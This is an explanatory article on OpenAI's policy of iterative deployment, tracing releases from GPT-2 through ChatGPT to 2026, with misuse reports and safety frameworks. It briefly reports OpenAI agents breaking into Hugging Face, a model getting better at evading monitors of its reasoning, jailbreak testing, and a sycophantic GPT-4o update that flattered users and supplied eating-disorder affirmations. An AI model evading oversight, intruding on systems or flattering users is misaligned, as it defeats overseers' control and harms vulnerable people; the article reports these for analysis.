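# OpenAI's iterative deployment: the case for releasing AI models step by step, and its record from 2019 to 2026

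## What does OpenAI mean by iterative deployment?

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successively stronger AI models and using what it learns from each one to prepare the next. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, presents the policy as a safety measure. Its leaders argue that real use exposes dangers that laboratory tests miss, that society needs time to get used to the technology, and that many small steps are safer than one large one. Critics say that the releases started a race among AI companies, and that the policy suits a business that makes money by selling access to its models.

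OpenAI has kept to the policy despite considerable trouble. In July 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed such incidents in November at the DealBook Summit in New York. He called them lessons and said facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times's report.

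### Models, releases and safety reports

A language model is a program that predicts text. To build one, developers run a very large body of writing through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next token, a fragment of text that is often a short word. They then train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. A reasoning model gets extra training in working through a problem at length before it answers. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to a browser or a command line and letting it act over many steps.

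Deploying a model means putting it to use outside research, and the method of deployment determines how much control the developer keeps. ChatGPT users type into a website or app while the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Through an API, an interface for programmers, other companies' software sends text to the model, and the companies pay by the token. GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. With both ChatGPT and the API, OpenAI can monitor traffic, ban users, and change or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls, because anyone can then copy the model, run it in private and retrain it to drop its refusals, and nobody can recall it. Developers also use their models themselves, before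 or without any public release, which is called internal deployment.

Before a release, red teamers try to make the model do harmful things, so that the developer finds weaknesses before others do. OpenAI reports on this and its other safety tests in a system card published with the model. Some of these cards are frank about problems. In the latest one, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

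A system card also contains the model's ratings under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI (2023) introduced the rules, it said its experience of iterative deployment had improved its safety procedures. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under this version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

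A model rates High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented new one. In cybersecurity, a model that automates entire attacks on reasonably well defended targets is High. One that finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help is Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. It must have them during development for a Critical model, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified what those safeguards would be. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

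Neither rating prevents OpenAI from releasing a model. Fortune (2025) reported that under the older rules, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating in cybersecurity and High ratings in the other two areas.

### Four claims and their tests

OpenAI set out its doctrine of iterative deployment in two main texts. It published the first, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. That text uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The second, *How we think about safety and alignment*, dates from 2025. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The texts make several arguments without clearly separating them. Each argument needs its own evidence, because one may hold while another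 fails.

**Learning from use.** OpenAI argues in both texts that it learns things from deployment that it could not learn from research alone. In 2023 it said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult, and it proposed a tight loop of rapid learning and careful correction. In 2025 it made a principle of testing systems in the real world and letting the threats that appear there guide the next generation of safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, applied the same reasoning to the product in April 2026, when he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company needed feedback from people using the technology at work to develop it further.

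A case supporting this claim would be one in which users or attackers do something with a released model that the testers had not foreseen, and OpenAI notices and improves the next model or its safeguards as a result. The claim is weaker if the testers already knew of the failure or could have found it with a few more weeks of work, or if OpenAI learned the lesson but did nothing about it. A lesson also counts in favour of public release only if OpenAI could not have learned it from a smaller trial, which is harder to judge.

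During limited internal use at OpenAI, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the experience as support for iterative deployment. The episode does support the view that fixed tests fall short, but OpenAI learned this from its own staff's use of the model, not the public's.

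OpenAI concedes in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework that experience also has a limit. It says past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but developers may need significant safeguards against kinds of severe harm that have never occurred. Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, have to be in place before the first one happens.

**Time to adapt.** In the 2023 text, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the good and bad effects themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It hoped people could work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The relevant measure is adaptation time, the interval between the public appearance of a capability and the arrival of a stronger one.

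The claim would be supported if institutions responded to what one model did before the next arrived, for example if a legislature passed a rule or a software maker fixed flaws in its products. It would be undermined if the intervals between models became too short for any legislature to keep up, or if they were long enough but went unused. In December 2026 Altman said that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*. If each step is larger than the last or comes sooner, releasing every model in turn does not by itself make the transition gradual.

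OpenAI wants to avoid what it calls a "one shot to get it right" scenario, in which a very powerful system arrives, nobody has experience with anything like it, and its makers cannot repair their first serious mistake. Deploying weaker versions first lets developers make mistakes that are small enough to correct. OpenAI added in 2023 that a slower takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is easier to make safe. Defenders of early release also argue that if developers hold abilities back, those abilities accumulate and may arrive all at once. They call this build-up capability overhang.

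The record supports this claim to the extent that each released model is a modest advance on the one before, safeguards that worked on one model still mostly work on the next, and OpenAI can undo the damage when something goes wrong. A leap in dangerous ability between consecutive releases, or harm that nobody can reverse, would count against it. The claim could also fail less visibly if the releases attract money and rivals, because the steps may stay small while the time to learn from each one shrinks.

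**Wide use.** OpenAI wrote in 2023 that more use of AI would generally lead to good, and named API access and open-sourcing as ways to promote that use. It expected wider access to bring better research, more benefits, less concentrated power, and new ideas from a broader set of people. This argument is mostly about who gains from AI, and it could be true even if releases did nothing to prevent accidents.

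Discoveries that outside researchers made because they had the models would support this claim, as would gains that reached people well beyond the technology industry. Misuse that outweighed the gains would be evidence against it. So would OpenAI keeping the strongest functions for a chosen few, or power concentrating in the handful of companies that run the models. The claim is also in tension with the argument from small steps. Selling access through an API lets OpenAI spread the use of a model while keeping control of it. Publishing the weights would spread control too, but OpenAI could then no longer correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

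### The premise of continuous progress

OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. In 2025, it said that it now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. The case for learning from one model to make the next one safe rests on that newer view.

If the decisive AI system arrives suddenly, experience with today's models will help little, so it makes sense to practise for that arrival by treating weak systems with exaggerated care. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the gradual release of GPT-2 already was iterative deployment, The Decoder reported. If each system instead resembles the one before, developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. On that view,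 OpenAI says, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

This is why OpenAI compared the ChatGPT release to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. People who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump saw the release as a setback for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. On this account, the dispute over ChatGPT stems from a disagreement about how AI will progress.

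Mowshowitz rejects that account in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a surge of interest and spending across the field, bring OpenAI a great deal of money and attention, and turn it into a product company. Whether those effects were good is debatable, but the answer has little to do with whether progress is continuous. He seems right. If a race leaves less time for safety work, it does so whether or not progress is continuous, and OpenAI's comparison leaves the race out.

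His other objection is that a model's abilities may grow continuously while the danger does not, because at some point the precautions that worked on earlier models stop working or no longer fit the threat. He lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, among the plausible past discontinuities. He still supports iterative deployment for present models, with proper precautions, and thinks it can be great if developers use it partly to figure out when to stop. He would also allow a developer to move faster while it keeps the weights to itself, since it then has better options if something goes wrong.

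OpenAI's own statements allow for the objection. In 2023 it expected that even a transition that started slowly would go quickly in its final stages. In 2025 it cautioned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He recalled the night in 2023 when early results with reasoning models convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. In a passage that skybrian posted to the discussion site Tildes, Pachocki predicted that if development stays on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the earlier ones.

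The most useful test of the premise is therefore whether experience with one model lets developers predict how the next one will fail. Smooth improvement on benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, is weaker evidence. A new kind of failure, like the one OpenAI found in its internal trial of the long-running model, weighs against the premise even if benchmark scores improve smoothly. Release policy also affects how progress looks from outside. If a company keeps its strongest models to itself for a year, it may see steady improvement while the public sees a sudden jump.

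### The limits that OpenAI wrote in

OpenAI never promised to release every model. In 2023 it said that it would grow more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI, and that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Its examples of harms were empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race".

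OpenAI's promise came without a threshold, a measure of the race or an outside judge, so readers can check it only against what the company does. OpenAI would keep the promise if it slowed or withheld releases when the harms mounted, even while rivals pressed on. Acknowledging an unsafe race but carrying on at the same pace, or using the race as a reason to hurry, would break it. Altman has at least acknowledged the problem, calling the "race dynamic" a bad thing at the DealBook Summit and saying that the time called for more caution, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported.

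Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune described this as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model once a rival had done so, but that description leaves out these conditions. Even with the conditions, the policy differs from OpenAI's position in 2023, when it treated a race as a possible reason to hold back.

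In 2025, OpenAI listed alternatives to full release for models whose risks outweigh their benefits. It might test them in secure, controlled settings, deploy them in constrained environments, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the AI had developed. Each option keeps some of the four claimed advantages and loses others. OpenAI can learn about a model from controlled tests, but society gains no experience of it. Trusted users can find more faults and prepare defences, but access would be unequal. If OpenAI released only a medicine or a piece of software that the AI had designed, many people might benefit but learn almost nothing about the AI itself. Success with a restricted release is therefore weak evidence for the claims about society at large.

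In both texts OpenAI was mainly concerned with what happens once a model leaves the laboratory. During 2026 it shifted more of its rules to earlier stages, while models are still being developed. In August, after pausing some training, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In September it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers of the most capable models should have to document their safety before continuing any run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

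By November OpenAI was dividing a model's life into research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. A model therefore has to pass two reviews before OpenAI can learn anything about it from the public. OpenAI accepted in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases.

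## How did OpenAI move from withholding GPT-2 to releasing ChatGPT?

OpenAI first held back a language model on safety grounds in February 2019. By the end of 2022 it was offering a much stronger one free to almost anyone who signed up. It changed its release method several times in between and gave reasons each time.

### GPT-2: one model in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained on text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, but it also made obvious errors, such as describing fires under water, and users usually needed a few tries to get a good sample.

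*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) warned that people could use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released only a version less than a tenth of the size. It first gave this version's size as 117 million parameters and later corrected the figure to 124 million. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

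Fear of misuse was only one of the motives. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, some of them OpenAI staff. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, remembered colleagues urging the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two later, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Brexit and was alarmed at how good it had become. But Cameron also described the decision to withhold it as symbolic, a chance to depart from the default of publishing everything. Cameron argued that if researchers did not start changing their habits while the stakes were low, they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would matter.

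OpenAI also faced competition. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related model design and listed writing long, realistic articles as one of its possible uses. Cameron and others at OpenAI read it and concluded that they should frame the subject before somebody else did.

In early May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and gave two larger ones to partners in AI and security research. It now used the term "staged release" for the first time, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The pauses between releases would let people study each model, discuss its implications and evaluate the effects of the last release. OpenAI thought the new version carried a much lower risk of misuse than the full one, and believed that many others could already train something similar.

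The third version, with 774 million parameters, followed on 20 August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had also arranged for four research institutions to examine the 774-million version and the unreleased full model:

- Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use the model.
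- The University of Oregon built tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had retrained the model on a special subject.

In early research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen among GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. It planned to publish the full model in a few months, but said it might change the plan if a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason to.

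On 22 August, before OpenAI had released the full-size model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own copy of it. They had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, and they trained the model with free cloud computing from Google, which they estimated was worth about $50,000. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model had therefore delayed public access to a comparable one by about six months.

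Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported that OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the last in the series, on 5 November. OpenAI's partners at Cornell had asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model got 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI treated the small increase over the 774-million version's score as a reason to release the full model, even though the Middlebury researchers had shown that they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

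Detection remained a weak defence. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use on its own. In August it had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If a filter with a 5% error rate in both directions checked a million texts, 10,000 of them machine-written, it would catch 9,500 of those but also wrongly flag 49,500 written by people.

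OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Although others had released larger models since August, OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release to study.

OpenAI published its conclusions in a technical report in August and revised it in November. According to MIT Technology Review, the company found both staged release and research partnerships worth repeating because they had helped it anticipate malicious uses. It recommended better ways for AI organisations to weigh the trade-offs of publication, share the work of risk analysis and talk to one another before releasing models. OpenAI reported some success in talking to other organisations before release, as Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington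 had adopted similar staged releases for their own models.

That cooperation was fragile because staged release works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. Shevlane argues that AI research is badly organised for such restraint. He notes that the papers accepted at one major conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations. Most of the techniques needed to copy a new model are already in the literature, and researchers build careers by publishing.

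### The objections in 2019

Many researchers thought the fear was overblown. According to IEEE Spectrum, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton tweeted that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how unremarkable the technology was. Others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. That suspicion was hard to avoid. As Shevlane explains, when a lab says its model is dangerous because it can do something new, it is also claiming a breakthrough.

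Hugh Zhang made a fuller case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, so societies have to restrict access. A deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know what it can do, so the best defence is to make it widely known. Zhang thought none of the samples OpenAI had shown was good enough for direct misuse. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

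The comparison with Photoshop is imperfect because forging a photograph takes effort each time, while a text generator can produce any number of forgeries with little. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* made a similar point in reply, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The other main complaint was that OpenAI had shut out the people who could have tested its claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that a few journalists got access to the full model before publication while academics did not. OpenAI had published a list of general risks rather than a proper assessment, and outsiders could not check the risks or look for remedies. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping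 a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. No manufacturer could repair society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had given "no date or plan for final release".

Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding GPT-2 would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious groups from replicating it. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI answered that the company was cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones.

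OpenAI met some of these objections later in the year. It had a plan by May and academic partners by August, and it published what it had learned about misuse alongside the final model. But until November, it still chose who could study the full model. Shevlane found that OpenAI put limiting the model's spread ahead of researchers' access when the two conflicted.

### GPT-3: access without the weights

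OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, at all. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 and on 11 June opened a private beta that let invited users access it through an API.

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open publication. First, selling access would help pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy. Second, the models were so large that few organisations could have run them anyway, and an API would let smaller companies use them. Third, nobody could predict every use, so it seemed safer to start with few users and widen access over time through an API, which let OpenAI adjust or cut off access if a use proved harmful. The funding reason followed OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019 and a $1 billion investment that year from Microsoft,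 which also obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020.

OpenAI admitted developers from a waitlist in batches. They could then experiment, but they needed approval before offering an application to the public. In this production review, OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. A tool that summarised a company's documents was easier to approve than one that let strangers generate any text they liked. OpenAI said it would end access for applications that harassed or deceived people, produced spam or had too few safeguards against misuse by their users.

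OpenAI removed the waitlist for its API on 18 November 2021, seventeen months after the launch, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start using it immediately. OpenAI said progress on safety had made this possible, including models that followed instructions more reliably and a filter for harmful text. It kept its rules on permitted uses.

After OpenAI published a version of GPT-2, it could decide only whether to publish the next one. By releasing GPT-3 through an API, it kept control of the model and could reverse its decisions. Iterative deployment in its present form depends on that control. OpenAI also learned from the API about kinds of misuse it had not expected. Shevlane studied three new ways of sharing research, and he considers the API the most radical departure from scientific practice and the one that gives the laboratory the most responsibility for the effects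 of its technology.

OpenAI followed the same pattern more quickly with DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. It announced the model in April 2022 and gave a small group access, admitted up to 1,000 people a week from May, began inviting a million from the waitlist in July and dropped the waitlist on 28 September. Meanwhile Stability AI, a British company, tried to stage the release of its image model, Stable Diffusion, by hosting it before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). By August, anyone with a good graphics card could generate images without joining OpenAI's waitlist.

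### ChatGPT: a research preview for everyone

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which improved on GPT-3. Human trainers wrote example conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model towards answers people preferred. Similar models were already available through the API, but the chat format made such models much easier for ordinary people to use.

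OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-4, its next large model, in early 2023. But in mid-November 2022 its leaders told staff to get a chatbot based on an older model ready in about two weeks, Kevin Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. The leaders worried that a rival might release a chatbot first, and they thought feedback on the older model would help them improve GPT-4.

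*Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) describes disagreement among the staff. Some were uneasy about the hurry because the company was already stretched by work on GPT-4, and its tool for monitoring how people used its products was only months old and unfinished. Others thought a chatbot would bring few new problems, since OpenAI had already tested and refined the underlying model. Both sides had a point, because the model's abilities were familiar but OpenAI had no experience of so many people using them at once.

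OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November as a free research preview, to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that the chatbot could give plausible but wrong answers. It also called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems" and credited lessons from GPT-3 for some of the chatbot's safeguards. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the board had not known of the launch in advance and learned of it on Twitter.

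The company expected modest interest. Hao and Warzel reported that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Altman announced on 5 December that it had passed one million users. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. Its success also led competitors to rush to respond.

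ChatGPT was a small advance in capability, but it reached far more people than OpenAI's earlier releases. OpenAI had used waitlists for GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, which would have let it stop admitting people while it studied the first users. ChatGPT had no waitlist, so OpenAI could still change the model or shut the service down, but it could not learn from the first 100,000 users before admitting the next million.

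### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI and Brundage, who is listed first on the May 2019 update, now disagree about what the GPT-2 release meant. In 2025 OpenAI attributed its approach to "outsized caution" stemming from its earlier belief in a sudden jump to AGI. Brundage replied that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on viewing AGI as discontinuous. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported his reply and his fear that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

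The 2019 documents support Brundage on the motive. In its announcements of February, August and November, OpenAI wrote about fake news, spam, impersonation and extremist propaganda, and mentioned neither AGI nor a sudden jump. It expected its safety concerns to "grow over time" and performance to improve with more computing power and data, which suggests continuous progress. Cameron's account supports OpenAI's version in one respect, since the staff did want to practise for stronger models. But Cameron wanted to practise because progress was rapid and speeding up, which doesn't imply a sudden jump. Cameron spoke to Shevlane years before this dispute began, so the account is unlikely to be a response to it.

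Brundage is right about the method for most of 2019, but not for February. In its first announcement that month, OpenAI released a small model, refused to release the large one and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revised stance. From then on, OpenAI used what it learned from one version to decide about the next.

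Even so, OpenAI had already trained all four versions. The lessons affected when it published the larger ones, but it did not use them to make those versions safer. Using lessons that way became far easier once OpenAI had the API. "Foreshadowed" is therefore the more accurate of Brundage's two descriptions.

It is harder to settle whether the caution was excessive. The full model turned out to be only slightly more convincing than the one before it, and OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months. But the public had only the smaller versions for most of that time, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February. OpenAI also had good reason to be unsure in February, because the Cornell and Middlebury results did not yet exist.

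Nolan noted that OpenAI did not mention staged deployment in its 2025 account. With GPT-2, a bad result from a partner could have stopped the release of the next version before anyone outside had it. By 2025, OpenAI reserved limited access for unusually risky models and no longer presented staged deployment as the normal way to release a model whose risks it did not yet know.

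## What has OpenAI learned from public use?

OpenAI has reported lessons from public use on subjects ranging from medical spam to suicide, and several clearly surprised the company. How strongly a lesson supports public release depends on how long the harm lasted, who noticed it and whether the fix still worked in later models.

The main weakness of the evidence is that OpenAI selects and reports most of it. Outsiders cannot see its traffic. They can compare its account with what users, journalists and courts reveal, but they cannot count the misuse that OpenAI never noticed or chose not to publish.

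### What GPT-3's first users did

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) sums up almost two years of offering GPT-3 through the API. As with GPT-2, the company had worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It had designed its rules and detection tools against misleading political text, and against malware written with Codex, its programming model. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen such uses or not expected them to be so common.

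OpenAI detected this misuse itself and revised its tools and policies in response. It admitted it had been slow to deal with some cases because it had no clear policy on them. The post gives no dates or counts for particular kinds of misuse, so readers cannot tell how long the spammers operated or how many people they reached.

OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then tried out longer texts with a small number of customers and found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. This lesson came from a pilot, so it supports limited release at least as much as public release.

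OpenAI also found that academic benchmarks missed many of the risks it saw in practice. Some measured a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model will write freely, and prompts unlike those of real customers. They could also overlook erotic content, which OpenAI had found was associated with misuse.

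In response, OpenAI developed its own measures of toxicity and its own classifiers, which sort text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm, and used both to improve the training data for later models. This is the clearest example in the 2022 post of experience with one model changing how OpenAI built the next. But the company could have avoided part of the problem without learning from users. It conceded that it had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and so had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

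### Jailbreaks and banned accounts

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and ChatGPT's users have been finding them since its launch. OpenAI tests its models by inserting known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and checking whether the model still refuses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. On requests about non-violent crime, the August version avoided a forbidden answer 92.6% of the time and the October version 95.7%. The scores for violence, sexual content and abuse improved less.

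Known jailbreaks therefore worked less often, though about one in 23 attempts in the crime category still succeeded. A test made of known jailbreaks cannot measure how a model will handle new ones, so OpenAI still depends on users and red teamers to find them.

Many people who misuse ChatGPT don't need a jailbreak because their requests look ordinary. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. It added that a meaningful share of the activity fell into a grey zone. Translating a text, modifying code or creating a website may be innocent or part of a fraud, depending on the context. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), attackers were increasingly adding AI to their existing tools rather than inventing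 new methods around it.

The 2026 reports describe the same mixture of crime and propaganda. In February OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Other users had posed as law firms and American officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers.

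OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that targeted American politics. The operators tried to stir up anger about data centres and tariffs but, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, achieved basically nothing. In August the company banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described expert community, as it reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

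The two operations that OpenAI exposed on 8 October had more effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. In Dark Clark, Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one such event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

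OpenAI gave Dark Clark the second-highest rating on a scale for the impact of influence operations, the first time it had rated one so high, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Yet the operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told WXXI News that relying on ChatGPT for this work had helped get them caught. OpenAI could read the reports only because the model ran on its own systems, so the episode is good evidence for keeping control of the weights. The reports do not reliably show how well the campaign worked, because the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for, and OpenAI could not confirm all of their claims.

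In Bogus Bylines, Iranian accounts used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. CNA dated the articles from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation had been placing articles for over a year when OpenAI announced the bans. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned in either operation. Banning an account does not stop the people behind it from opening another or moving to a rival's model.

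The October findings also cast doubt on OpenAI's suspicion in 2022, based on GPT-3, that short posts were the greater danger. In 2026 it found that campaigns reached more people by getting stories into established media than by running fake social media accounts. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reported the same pattern across the 30 influence operations that OpenAI had studied since early 2024. Bogus Bylines' articles were rated Category 4 for impact, while its social media posts were rated Category 2.

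### Training models on what users like

In 2022, OpenAI concluded from its experience with InstructGPT that safety work could also make a product more useful. Researchers had developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, as a step towards solving long-term alignment problems, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. OpenAI cautioned that safety and usefulness would not always go together, since stronger systems might need longer testing and what benefits a customer could harm society. It built on this kind of training for ChatGPT, and in 2025 it found that users could also like a model for bad reasons.

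On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with an updated version. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

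OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to the last stage of training. During reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers. OpenAI had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes that made better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

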